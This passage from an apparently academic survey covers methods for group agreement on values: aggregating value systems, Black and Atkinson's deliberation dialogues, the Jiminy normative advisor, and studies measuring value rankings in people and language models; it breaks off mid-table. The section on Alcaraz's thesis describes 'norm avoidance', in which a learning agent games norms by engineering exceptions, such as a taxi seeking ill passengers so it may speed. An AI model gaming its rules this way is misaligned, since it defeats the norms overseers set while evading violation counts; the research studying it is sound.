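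A method by Lera-Leri and colleagues covers a range of options between the two views. It finds the value system closest to everyone's, and a parameter *p* determines how much large distances count. Suppose three people each divide 100 points between safety and cost, and give safety 20, 30 and 90 points. With *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance and gives safety 30 points, the middle figure. As *p* grows without limit, the method minimises the largest distance and gives safety 55 points, halfway between the lowest and highest figures. If the method is applied to verdicts instead of value systems, mean agreement corresponds to *p* = 1 and minimal agreement to unlimited *p*.

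In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) doubt that a varied population needs a single value system. In their method, people say how far they are willing to move from the weights they give their values and from their views of how well each option serves each value. Those who are close enough form groups, and each group agrees on a shared value system.

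Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on survey data from 876 people in a Dutch municipality who had evaluated six energy policies. They took their estimates of each person's value system from an earlier study, which had inferred five values from the reasons people gave, and they set everyone's tolerance from the distances between participants. The smallest tolerance gave 45 groups, many with a single member, and the next smallest gave eight. One of these eight groups put the policy of becoming the whole country's sustainable energy provider first and another put it last, a conflict that a single value system would have hidden.

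In the same test, Lera-Leri and colleagues' method with *p* = 1 left some participants very far from the shared value system. The version that protects the worst-off narrowed the gaps, but most participants were closer to their group's value system under the new method. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a small group of similar people has a value system close to each member's own, and a person alone in a group keeps their own. The municipality would also still have to choose a single policy, unless it could adopt different ones in different areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest.

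### Measuring agreement and imposing a ranking

These methods try to keep the group's values close to those of its members, while Kampik and Nieves measure how close the members' verdicts are. The two can differ a great deal. Take all seven arguments in the diesel dispute as the topic, and compare the Borda ranking with two others that each swap one neighbouring pair of values:

| Collective ranking | Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean |
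|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure (Borda) | {*B*, *D*, *F*} | 1 | 6/7 | 0 | 13/21 |
| Economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | {*A*, *B*, *D*, *F*} | 6/7 | 1 | 1/7 | 2/3 |
| Fairness, economy, environment, infrastructure | {*A*, *C*, *D*, *F*} | 4/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The panel's mean agreement is 2/3 and its minimal agreement is 3/7. The second ranking reaches the best mean and the third reaches the best minimum, and the ban is accepted under both. The Borda ranking reaches neither, and Expert 3 disagrees with its result on every argument.

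A merged ranking can even overturn a conclusion that everyone accepts. Suppose a panel has two members, one with the second ranking in the table and one with the third. Both accept the ban, so their agreement on it is 1. Under the Borda rule, economy gets 5 points, fairness 4, environment 3 and infrastructure 0. This gives the ranking in the first row, under which the ban is rejected. The rule preserves every preference between values that the two members share, but it can still overturn a conclusion that they accept for different reasons. Only objectively acceptable arguments are certain to remain accepted, because they are accepted under every complete ranking, including a merged one.

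A degree of agreement only describes the members' verdicts, whereas a collective ranking replaces their own rankings when the group decides. The advantage of a collective ranking is that the group can reuse it. If the same city later has to decide about wood stoves, the panel can apply its ranking to the new arguments without voting on the values again. A group that wants a collective ranking should choose its rule for merging rankings before it knows which verdict the rule will give, since swapping two neighbouring values was enough to reverse the decision on diesel cars.

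## Reaching a shared decision while values still differ

A group that only has to agree on what to do next doesn't need to change or merge its members' value rankings. In one method, two agents exchange arguments until both accept the same action, each for its own reasons. In another, a program called Jiminy collects arguments from several stakeholders and, if the arguments conflict, applies rules about whose norms prevail.

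### A dialogue about what to do

*Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) describes a dialogue between two software agents that share a goal but rank values differently. Each agent knows some actions that would achieve the goal, and which values these actions promote or demote. From this it builds arguments that each combine an action, the goal, a value, and a plus or minus sign. If the goal is to do something together on Saturday, the argument (picnic, Saturday, money, +) means that a picnic would achieve the goal and promote saving money. With a minus sign, the argument counts against the picnic because the picnic would demote that value.

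The attacks follow from the form of the arguments:

- An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action, and nothing attacks it back.
- Two arguments for different actions attack each other.
- Two arguments for the same action attack each other if they rest on different values.

The third rule may look odd, because the two arguments recommend the same action. It means that an agent accepts an action on the basis of only one value.

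Each agent has a complete ranking of the values. One-way attacks follow the usual defeat rule, but when two arguments attack each other, one defeats the other only if its value ranks strictly higher. So if two actions promote the same value, neither action's argument defeats the other's, and the agent is content with either.

With these definitions, an agent can find out which actions it accepts in two steps:

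1. Set aside every argument for an action if some argument against that action rests on a value the agent ranks at least as high.
2. From the remaining arguments for actions, keep those with the highest-ranked value. The agent accepts the actions they recommend.

Black and Atkinson call the value in the second step the agent's *winning value*. It need not be the agent's favourite value, since the first step may have eliminated every argument from that favourite.

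One agent opens the dialogue by naming the goal, and the two then take turns. At each turn an agent can assert an argument, agree to an action or move to close. It follows a fixed order of priorities:

1. If the other agent has proposed an action that it accepts, it agrees.
2. Otherwise it asserts a new argument for an action that it accepts.
3. If it has none left, it asserts an argument against a proposed action that it does not accept.
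4. If it has none of those either, it moves to close.

The dialogue succeeds when the agents agree to the same action in consecutive turns, and it fails when both move to close in consecutive turns. If an agent agrees to an action but the dialogue does not then succeed, that agent must offer a new argument before it can agree to the action again.

### Choosing arguments for the listener

An agent often has several arguments to choose from. It picks the one whose value is most likely to be the other agent's winning value, according to a model that gives each value a number between 0 and 1. If the other agent does not agree to the proposed action, the first agent lowers its number for the value it used. The size of the reduction depends on what it has not yet said:

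| Other arguments for actions from the same value | Arguments against actions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| some left | some left | −0.1 |
| some left | none left | −0.2 |
| none left | some left | −0.4 |
| none left | none left | set to 0 |

Unstated objections matter because the listener may prefer another action. If the speaker can still defeat the argument for that action, the value the speaker used may yet succeed. Black and Atkinson chose the sizes of the reductions without testing them and leave open when an agent should raise a number.

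In their example, two agents, here called Pia and Rolf, want to do something together on Saturday. Pia ranks company first, then distance, variety and money, and Rolf ranks these values in the reverse order. Pia knows one argument for a restaurant, based on company, and three for a picnic, based on company, distance and money. Rolf knows only two objections, that the restaurant is far away and that a picnic would offer no variety.

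Pia starts by assigning 1 to company, 0.9 to distance, and 0.8 each to variety and money. She first proposes the restaurant because they would have each other's company. Rolf ranks distance above company, so he objects that the restaurant is too far. Pia lowers company to 0.8. Distance now has the highest number, so she proposes a picnic because it is nearby. Rolf ranks variety above distance and objects again.

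Pia lowers distance to 0.7 and argues that a picnic is cheap. She should set distance to 0 under the rule in the table, because she has nothing left to say about it, but her next move would be the same. Rolf ranks money above variety, so his objection does not defeat this argument. They both agree to the picnic.

Pia's last proposal was partly a guess. Company, variety and money were all at 0.8 before she made it, so she could just as well have argued for the picnic on the grounds of company. Rolf would have rejected that argument, and she would have turned to money one exchange later.

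Pia accepts the picnic because of the company, and Rolf accepts it because of the price. Pia persuaded Rolf by arguing from his values, as Bench-Capon recommends. She does not accept that argument herself, since she ranks variety above money.

The degrees of agreement show that Pia and Rolf agree on little apart from the decision. Their minimal agreement is 1 when the topic is whether to have a picnic. When the topic is the four arguments for going somewhere, it falls to 1/2, the lowest possible score for two parties, because they differ on three of the four. Pia accepts the two arguments based on company, and Rolf accepts only the one based on money.

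### What the agents leave unsaid

Black and Atkinson proved that every dialogue ends, and that when it ends in agreement, both agents accept the action, given the arguments each has heard. They also proved a result about actions that both agents would accept if they pooled all their arguments. If one agent accepts such an action at some point in the dialogue and has correctly identified the other's winning value, the dialogue will end in agreement.

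However, they may agree on a different action, and it may be one that neither would accept after hearing everything. Black and Atkinson prove this with an abstract example, which we can read as a choice between a beach and a museum:

- The first agent knows that the museum offers culture and that the beach is noisy. It ranks safety first, then relaxation, culture and quiet.
- The second agent knows that the beach is relaxing and that it has dangerous currents. It ranks quiet first, then relaxation, culture and safety.

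The second agent proposes the beach because it is relaxing. The first ranks relaxation above culture and cares little about noise, so it agrees. Agents argue only against actions they do not accept, so the first does not mention the noise, which would have put off the second, and the second does not mention the currents, which would have put off the first. If they had pooled their arguments, both would have rejected the beach and accepted the museum.

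Silence can also prevent an agreement. Suppose two agents each know one argument for the same action and one objection to it, and each finds its own objection stronger. Each agent's argument might still persuade the other. But an agent only argues for actions it accepts, so neither says anything and both move to close the dialogue.

Black and Atkinson conclude that their strategy is unsuitable where the agents must find an action that both would accept with full information, but may be good enough where any agreement will do. In the beach example, each agent could address this by mentioning every drawback it knows, but that would make dialogues longer, and an agent that wants to get its way would have a reason to keep quiet. Black and Atkinson assume that the agents do not mislead each other, but an agent can follow all their rules and still leave out what the other most needs to know.

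### Simulated dialogues

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, tested how often deliberation dialogues succeed. They generated random disputes in which the number of values and the number of actions were each 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The number of arguments ranged from two to twice the number of values times the number of actions, since each value can count for or against each action. Each agent received half the arguments and a random ranking of the values. They ran 1,000 dialogues for every combination of values, actions and arguments, about 1.8 million in all.

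A simple search for consensus, in which the agents exchange no arguments and only check whether they already accept some action in common, failed more than half the time. The dialogue did better for every combination, and for some combinations up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement.

Agreement was more common when there were more actions and more values. With at least four of each, it was most frequent when the dispute contained about three quarters of all possible arguments. With only two values and at least four actions, it was most frequent at about half. Disputes with two actions had the lowest peak rates of agreement, probably because few alternatives remain when an agent rejects a proposal.

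Whenever both agents accepted some action at the start, their dialogue succeeded. Black and Bentley suspected that this always holds, and one can prove it from the rules. At first, both agents only offer arguments for actions they accept. If an argument persuades the listener, the two agree on that action, and otherwise the listener still accepts the same actions as before. Unless they agree on something else first, one of them eventually argues for the shared action, and the other agrees.

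Black and Bentley also scored the quality of each outcome by who would accept it if the agents pooled all their arguments. An outcome scored 3 if both agents would accept it, 2 if only one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if the agents reached no agreement. The search for consensus scored higher than the dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions, though, the two methods usually scored the same.

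The scoring slightly favours the dialogue. If the agents had several actions in common, Black and Bentley scored the simple method on the worst one, reasoning that it can guarantee nothing better. They also gave 1 point to an agreement that neither agent would accept with full information, and 0 to a failure to agree. One could argue that no agreement is better for a choice like the beach.

When a dispute contained more than about 80% of the possible arguments, or 95% if there were only two values, any agreement was likely to be one that neither agent would accept after hearing every argument. The reason is clearest when all possible arguments are present, because each argument for an action then faces an argument against it that appeals to the same value and defeats it. Agents who had heard all the arguments would accept no action, so they can agree only because they have not heard all the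 objections.

The simulation supports the claim that exchanging arguments is better than exchanging none. Black and Bentley left comparisons with voting and other ways of making a joint decision for later. They also doubt whether their random disputes resemble real ones, for example because objections are as common as arguments in favour. No argument was known to both agents at the start, and people who already share most of their information would have less to gain from talking. Black and Bentley do not mention the model of the other agent's winning value when they describe the strategy, so the results do not show how much that model helps.

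### Jiminy and the smart home

The people with a stake in how a device behaves are usually absent when it has to act, so they can't discuss the decision with each other. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) proposed representing each stakeholder inside the device by a set of norms, from which a program builds arguments. They named the design after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

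In their example, a family home with cameras and air sensors detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The system can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. There are three stakeholders:

| Stakeholder | Norms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly. If a child behaves badly, alert the parents. Once the parents know, do not alert the police. | Alert the parents but not the police |
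| Manufacturer | Do good to customers. Obey the law. Do not report customers to the police unless the law requires it. | Do not alert the police |
| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally. If someone acts illegally, alert the police. | Alert the police |

The family's child adds that smoking for a medical purpose may be legal. This would undermine the argument from the law, but the system has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument.

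The argument from the law and the two arguments against calling the police attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one in which the system alerts the police and one in which it does not.

To choose between the outcomes, the 2019 version did use a single ranking of values. Each norm promotes one or more values, and Liao and colleagues assumed the order, from highest to lowest, of legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health. They tried two ways of comparing the values behind each outcome. With a complete order like this one, the "democratic" principle means comparing the highest value on each side. Legality ranks highest, so the system alerts the police. The "elitist" principle compares the lowest value on each side, which is health for both, so the result is a tie.

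### Three steps towards a decision

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, replaced this ranking of values with a different procedure. They distinguish between norms that define what counts as what, norms that create obligations, and norms that permit exceptions. A dilemma arises when the stakeholders' norms lead to obligations that conflict. If there is one, Jiminy tries up to three steps:

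1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph. Some arguments may defeat others and leave no conflict between the remaining obligations.
2. It combines the norms themselves, so that it can build new arguments from the norms of different stakeholders.
3. It applies rules that specify which stakeholder prevails in the present circumstances, and changes the defeats accordingly.

The 2023 version uses a different main example, but the steps are easy to apply to the smart home. Combining the arguments does not settle whether to alert the police, because the arguments for and against defeat each other. Combining the norms helps somewhat, because the manufacturer does not want to report customers unless the law requires it, and the law's norms contain such a requirement. On a natural reading, the exception now applies and the manufacturer's argument against calling the police no longer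 holds.

The remaining conflict is between the family and the law. If the rule is that the family prevails when nobody is in danger, the system alerts only the parents. If the rule is that the law prevails whenever someone acts illegally, the system also calls the police. The ranking of values and the stakeholders' norms are the same in both cases, so the choice of rule decides the outcome.

Liao and colleagues work out one example in full, in which a smart speaker in Norway overhears evidence of a grave danger to society. Under the user's norms, the speaker should protect privacy and report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. Legal norms require the speaker to obey the law, and companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The manufacturer also supplies a definition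 under which a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

| Step | Outcomes that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Arguments combined | Collect data without permission and report the danger; *or* protect privacy |
| Norms combined | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger; *or* collect data without permission and report the danger; *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
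| Stakeholders ranked | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

Here the second step increases the number of conflicting pairs of obligations from two to five. The manufacturer's definition and the law's norm together produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR. This argument conflicts with collecting data without permission and brings back conflicts that the first step had removed.

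In a variant, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect users' privacy. Combined with the manufacturer's definition, this permission removes every conflict, and the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger. Pooling norms can therefore settle a dispute or add to it, depending on the content of the norms.

In the original example, the rules about stakeholders settle the conflict. One rule puts the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects user data. Another puts the law above the user if the data reveal a grave danger, and a third puts the user above the law if not. The user's privacy norm therefore loses, which lets the user's norm about reporting dangers succeed.

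Jiminy can stop as soon as a step removes all the conflicts. Liao and colleagues suggest this for sensitive applications, because it means ranking the stakeholders only as a last resort. A self-driving car could instead keep working through the steps until time runs out and follow the best advice it has by then.

### Who ranks the stakeholders

Jiminy's parties hold norms rather than ranked values, so its last step ranks the parties themselves. Liao and colleagues take the rules for this ranking as given and say only that their source depends on the field in which the device operates. In 2019 they expected certification authorities to set the order of values when approving a product, and suggested that users could set it for systems that can do little harm. The same bodies could presumably write the rules for ranking stakeholders, but they would often have an interest in the result, since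 a regulator is close to the law and a manufacturer could rank itself first.

A stakeholder who loses can object by disputing the facts that triggered the rule, or how another stakeholder classified them. In the speaker case, the user could argue that the conversation was a joke and revealed no danger. Liao and colleagues also include a safeguard against stakeholders who give themselves priority. If a rule puts a party first in life-threatening situations, and that party claims the situation is life-threatening, its claim has to hold up without the priority it would create.

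A stakeholder who loses cannot object to the rule that decided the matter, because only Jiminy's own norms can rank stakeholders. For example, a family that thinks the police have no business in its home cannot argue against a rule that favours the law. One possible remedy is to let people argue about the rankings, as in Modgil and Bench-Capon's model. In 2019, Liao and colleagues similarly suggested adding a layer of argumentation for deciding between values. But a debate about the rules can also end in a dilemma, and the last step is meant to end the debate.

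Their second concern about fairness is the order in which stakeholders submit their norms. If the norms of the manufacturer and the law come first, the user can read them before writing their own. For example, a user who knows that the manufacturer gives way to legal requirements could look for an exception in the law. Having everyone submit at the same time would remove this advantage, at least until someone revises their norms.

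### Jiminy as a supervisor for learning agents

Jiminy needs advance information about which situations are sensitive and what each action amounts to. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), adapted Jiminy for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. Leendert van der Torre, one of Jiminy's designers, supervised the thesis.

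Alcaraz gives several reasons why the original design does not suit such agents. Building and evaluating the argument graphs takes a lot of computation. Jiminy judges actions before the agent carries them out and does not adapt to their consequences, so its advice can be short-sighted. Jiminy also requires stakeholders to state all their norms and arguments explicitly. Some may refuse, especially if the device stores a model of their views that others could read.

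Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, uses an adjusted version of Jiminy as a supervisor during training. Stakeholders' representatives supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the agent's current situation or an exception holds. The supervisor turns the verdict into a numerical signal, and the agent learns from both this signal and its task reward. He wants agents to treat compliance as an obligation rather than something to trade against performance. If speeding only reduced a taxi agent's reward by a few points, a large enough fare could outweigh the penalty.

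He tested the system on a simulated autonomous taxi, with norms such as bans on speeding and on stopping on the road. He compared two versions of the learning agent and tracked their reward and norm violations during training. A second algorithm, ARIA, learns the exceptions to a norm from data about behaviour and represents them as an argument graph, so the designer does not have to write them all by hand. The exceptions therefore reflect how people have behaved, which is not necessarily what the stakeholders would approve.

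Alcaraz also identified a problem he calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms instead of following them. One way is to bring about an exception. Suppose a taxi may speed when a passenger is ill. An agent that wants to finish its trips quickly might learn to pick up ill passengers first, so that the speed limit no longer applies. It would never violate the norm, so counting violations would not reveal the problem. Alcaraz proposed ways to limit norm avoidance and tested them in small simulated environments, only some of which gave the agent a fully compliant route to its goal.

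Any method that lets circumstances decide which norm or stakeholder prevails is at risk if the agent can influence those circumstances. In Jiminy's speaker example, the law prevails over the user when the speaker detects a danger. A learning agent that earned more reward under the law's norms would have an incentive to detect dangers.

### Comparing the two methods

The dialogue is for exactly two agents, who have private information and can reject any proposal. Jiminy can represent any number of stakeholders, but they have to state their norms beforehand, and none has a veto.

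| | Dialogue | Jiminy |
|---|---|---|
| Does a decision always result? | No. Both agents may move to close. | No. Conflicts can remain after all three steps. |
| Must anyone change their values? | No | No, but a stakeholder's norms may be overridden. |
| Can each party be given a reason it accepts? | Yes, based on the arguments it has heard | Not always |

When a dialogue fails, the agents can try again or part, but a device may have to act at once. If the rules about stakeholders leave several outcomes or none, Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could leave the device free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest group of outcomes that do not conflict. The first option returns the decision to whoever designed the device's ordinary program. The second raises the question of which group to choose, and Liao and colleagues give no general answer.

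Neither method requires anyone to change their values. In the dialogue, Pia and Rolf still have opposite rankings after they agree on the picnic, so they may have to start over next Saturday. Pia does learn some of what Rolf cares about, which may shorten the next dialogue. Jiminy's rules carry over to later cases, as a merged ranking would, but the same stakeholder may lose every time the same circumstances arise.

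The methods differ most in the reasons they can give for a decision. An agent in the dialogue agrees only if it accepts some argument for the action, although the beach example shows that something the other agent left unsaid could defeat this argument. Jiminy can explain every recommendation by naming the norms behind it, the arguments it defeated and the rule that ranked the stakeholders. This explanation helps a stakeholder check the decision, but it may not include a reason the stakeholder considers good. If the law prevails over the family, the parents learn which rule led the system to call the police. They can "disagree and commit" only if they accepted the rule beforehand, for example when they bought the system.

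## Finding out how people and AI agents rank values

Measuring degrees of agreement, merging rankings and conducting dialogues about actions all require finding out how the parties rank values. A *stated* ranking is what a person or an AI agent reports when asked. An *inferred* ranking is what an observer works out from choices and reasons. An *assigned* ranking is one a developer gives an AI agent, usually in a prompt. An AI agent can have all three, and they can differ.

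### What one misread preference does

Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, use a dispute with only two arguments:

- *A* (evidence): The court should convict the defendant, because the evidence shows that he committed the crime.
- *B* (legality): Obtaining the evidence broke the law, so the court cannot use it to convict him.

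*B* attacks *A*. Suppose two jurors, Lena and Max, both rank evidence above legality. The attack fails for both, so they accept *A* and *B* and agree completely. The table shows what happens if a questionnaire records Max's ranking incorrectly.

| Recorded for Max | Max's verdict | Minimal agreement on *A* and *B* | Minimal agreement on *A* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence above legality (correct) | {*A*, *B*} | 1 | 1 |
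| Legality above evidence | {*B*} | 1/2 | 0 |
| No preference | {*B*} | 1/2 | 0 |

Failing to record Max's preference is as harmful here as reversing it, because an attack succeeds when a party has no preference. If two arguments attack each other, a missing preference can instead hide a disagreement. For example, if a survey misses one side's preference in the tax debate, that side counts as fully satisfied with either policy, and minimal agreement appears to be 1 instead of 1/2.

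Errors matter more in larger groups. If all jurors rank evidence first and a method gets each juror's ranking wrong one time in ten, independently, two jurors will appear to disagree about *A* 18% of the time, and a group of ten 65% of the time. Minimal agreement on *A* is 0 whenever jurors appear to disagree, but more than 99% of the time the median for the group of ten stays at 1.

### Asking people

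Psychologists measure values with questionnaires such as the Schwartz Value Survey. Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges basic values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) mention in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that such questionnaires are commonly criticized for being incomplete and ignoring context. For example, someone who usually ranks privacy above safety may reverse the order during an epidemic.

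The wording of the question used to find out how people rank values may also matter. Bodanza and Freidin asked 64 students to compare life with property directly, and another 62 to rate the importance of each from 1 to 10. They then tested the rule that people accept the arguments for the value they prefer. Its predictions were correct 72% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second. They suspect that people who rate values separately do not really compare them. But they also changed how the second group matched arguments with values, which may explain part of the difference.

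In the model, the ranking of values determines the conclusion, but people may even adjust their ranking to fit the conclusion. In another experiment, 74 students judged two versions of a criminal case that had the same structure but swapped the arguments for conviction and acquittal. Fifteen ranked evidence and legality differently in the two versions, mostly by moving to or from treating them as equal. They tended to give more weight to the value that helped the accused.

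### Inferring rankings from choices and reasons

Instead of asking people how they rank values, an observer can try to infer it from their choices, but several rankings often explain the same choice. A juror who accepts only *B* may rank legality first or have no preference. Someone who installs solar panels may care about the climate, their electricity bill, both or neither.

Liscio and colleagues therefore combine choices with the reasons people give for them. They used the Dutch energy survey that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues later used to test their method for forming groups. In it, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among the policies, and many explained their choices, giving 3,229 explanations in all. Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating each person's ranking: one from choices alone, one from reasons alone, and three from both.

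A person's choices and stated reasons sometimes conflict. For example, someone may support a policy that experts link to sustainability but mention only its economic efficiency. The three combined methods then give priority to the reasons, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. Resolving conflicts this way brought the estimates closer to the judgments of human evaluators.

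A conflict can mean that the software mislabeled the explanation, or that the person's choices and reasons really differ. Liscio and colleagues suggest asking the people with the largest conflicts first. They simulated this by giving the software the correct labels for those people's explanations, and the method did only about as well as standard ways of choosing which texts to check.

Stated reasons can also mislead if people think of them after choosing. Liscio and colleagues mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral choices come from intuition, but set it aside because they aim to support public deliberation.

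### Labelling the values in arguments

Rankings are only useful if we also know which value each argument promotes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* tested an early language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on this task and found that it did slightly worse than a smaller model trained specifically for it. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested another program that detects Schwartz's ten values in text. It scored 0.66 overall, where 1 is perfect, and its accuracy ranged from 51% for security to 82% for conformity.

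People also disagree about which value an argument promotes. Bench-Capon treats property as the value behind the argument that Hal must compensate Carla, but only one of the 64 students in Bodanza and Freidin's first experiment linked it to property alone, while 38% linked it to life alone and 31% to both. The questionnaire's layout greatly affected how students classified Christie's argument that someone too poor to pay may still take the insulin. In the first experiment, 11% linked it to life alone and most gave no answer. In the second, where students marked the values in a table, 69% linked it to life alone.

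A wrong label affects every party. If an analyst labels *B* with evidence instead of legality, *B* and *A* share a value and the attack succeeds for both Lena and Max. Both then wrongly reject *A*, but agreement is still 1, so the score doesn't reveal the error.

### Do rankings predict which arguments people accept?

Bodanza and Freidin ran four experiments with Argentine students who had no background in logic or argumentation theory. In the first two, the students judged Christie's version of the insulin case, with Hal renamed Martina. The model predicts that people will accept both the argument that she may take the insulin (*A*) and the argument from poverty (*D*), however they rank life and property. In the first experiment, 59% accepted *A* but only 1% accepted *D*.

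Many students seem to have used arguments that were not in the graph. When Bodanza and Freidin asked the second group what was missing from the debate, 19 of the 62 students added arguments or comments, and 11 of these opposed *D* or its conclusion. One pointed out that Carla's life would also be in danger if she ran out of insulin, the objection that Bench-Capon adds at the next stage of the dispute.

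Bodanza and Freidin also made predictions for each student from that student's own preferences, labels and views about which arguments defeat which. They compared the value-based model with Dung's framework and with the simple rule that people accept the arguments for the value they prefer.

| Correct predictions | Insulin, first group | Insulin, second group | Illegal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
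| Value-based model | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Dung's framework | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Preferred value alone | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The value-based model did slightly better than Dung's framework in all three experiments, but the simple rule beat the value-based model in two of them. The differences in the first experiment were within the margin of error.

The dispute about illegal evidence is the clearest test, because most of its 56 participants saw the attack and the values as the model represents them. The model predicts that everyone will accept *B*, because nothing attacks it. But 45% accepted only *A*, 27% accepted only *B*, and 14% accepted both. Bodanza and Freidin found that the model was right about six of the 27 students who labelled both arguments as expected and did not rank legality first. Among the students in this group who ranked evidence first, eight accepted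 only *A* and one accepted both.

Bodanza and Freidin conclude that people tend to reject an attacking argument when they rank its value below that of the argument it attacks. They suggest modelling this by reversing the attack, as Amgoud and Vesic do. But the wording of the question may also explain these eight answers. The students had to say which argument they would accept "as the winner", and a student can think *B* is a good objection without thinking it wins. In Bench-Capon's terms, a juror who ranks evidence first accepts both arguments, but only *A* is effective, because *B*'s attack fails.

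Neither explanation accounts for the choices of the students who considered the two values equally important. For them, *B* should defeat *A* whether failed attacks are deleted or reversed, but nine chose only *A* and five chose only *B*. These students may have thought that the arguments attack each other, a possibility that Bodanza and Freidin also raise.

The fourth experiment used the two versions of the criminal case and had three arguments. No student chose exactly the predicted sets, but about 35% chose at least one argument from them. The simple rule was right 77% of the time for students who saw one version first and 64% of the time for those who saw the other first.

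The participants were small groups of students judging a few short disputes. Bodanza and Freidin do not think the results refute the model as an account of how people *should* reason. But the results make it risky to predict a real group's verdicts from its rankings alone, so an analyst should also ask people which arguments they accept, if possible.

The weaker claim that values affect persuasion has more support. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) used language models to label the values in comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and found that persuasion was more common where the expressed values were aligned. Wolf and Hanel, in their *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report*, found that people judged pairs of arguments about Brexit slightly more persuasive when both rested on the same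 value than when they rested on opposing values. However, the pairing did not seem to change how people would vote in a second referendum.

### Giving an AI agent a value profile

With an AI agent, a developer can write the ranking into the prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme had a small, older language model continue 1,000 dialogues, first with a neutral instruction and then with an instruction to reply in line with a named value. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds that value in the reply. The average score rose from 0.57 with the neutral instruction to 0.83 with the value instruction, with the largest gain for self-direction (0.39 to 0.85) and the smallest for conformity (0.44 to 0.54). These scores depend on the unreliable detector described above, and expressing one value on request does not show that the model would rank it above another.

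In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested two pairs of conflicting values in ten-turn conversations: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. One language model acted as the assistant and another as the user, and each could be instructed to favour either side of a conflict. The three assistants were relatively small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Besides prompting them, the researchers tried changing their internal activations directly.

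Without instructions, the assistants generally leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether that side was the assistant's or the user's.

An assigned value could also fade quickly. In one test, a prompt told the Qwen model to favour self-direction while the user favoured security. The model's score for self-direction relative to security was 2.10 in the first turn, but between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Changing the activations made the assigned value fade less, but changes in some directions made the model repeat itself until the text was useless. The researchers took these scores from the models' internal activations and did not check them against human judgments, so they may not match what a reader would notice.

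An analyst who relies on the prompt may therefore compute agreement from a ranking that no longer describes the agent's behaviour. Measuring behaviour once does not solve this problem, because behaviour can depend on the setting. In one test in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a Llama model ranked 15 countries on six traits in five deployment contexts, such as news. Rewording the questions significantly changed 8.9% of the results, and changing the context changed 35.6%. The model ranked countries rather than values, but the results suggest that analysts should test an agent in the setting where it will work.

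*GYROval* (2026) places up to twenty models on cultural value scales, including one from sacred to secular, and checks whether they stay in the same order when conditions change. Changing the randomness of the answers affected the order least, and changing the role in which the models made decisions affected it most. The order could stay the same even if each model's ranking of its own values changed, because all the models could shift together.

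Models may also draw on fewer values than the people they stand in for. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with people on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where users ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, it compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. For the best single models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when people largely agreed, but about 34 points when they were evenly divided.

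Russo and colleagues then sorted the values in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% of those by people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. These counts don't show how models or people rank the values, but a developer who uses unprompted models to represent stakeholders could miss many of the values behind real disagreements.

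Telling the models to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did not help. Russo and colleagues had more success with value profiles, which list values that people often mention when discussing the topic. The profiles improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and increased the diversity of values by 13.1%.

### When language models debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, give reasons to doubt that AI agents who reach consensus in a discussion rank values similarly. They used 1,000 dilemmas from the same Reddit community, chosen because commenters disagreed most about them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each dilemma for up to four rounds and chose from five verdicts on who was to blame.

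In the *synchronous* format, two models answered independently, then read each other's answers and could change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's percentages for the three outcomes add up to 103% for Claude and Gemini, so the table's shares for that pair are only rough.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
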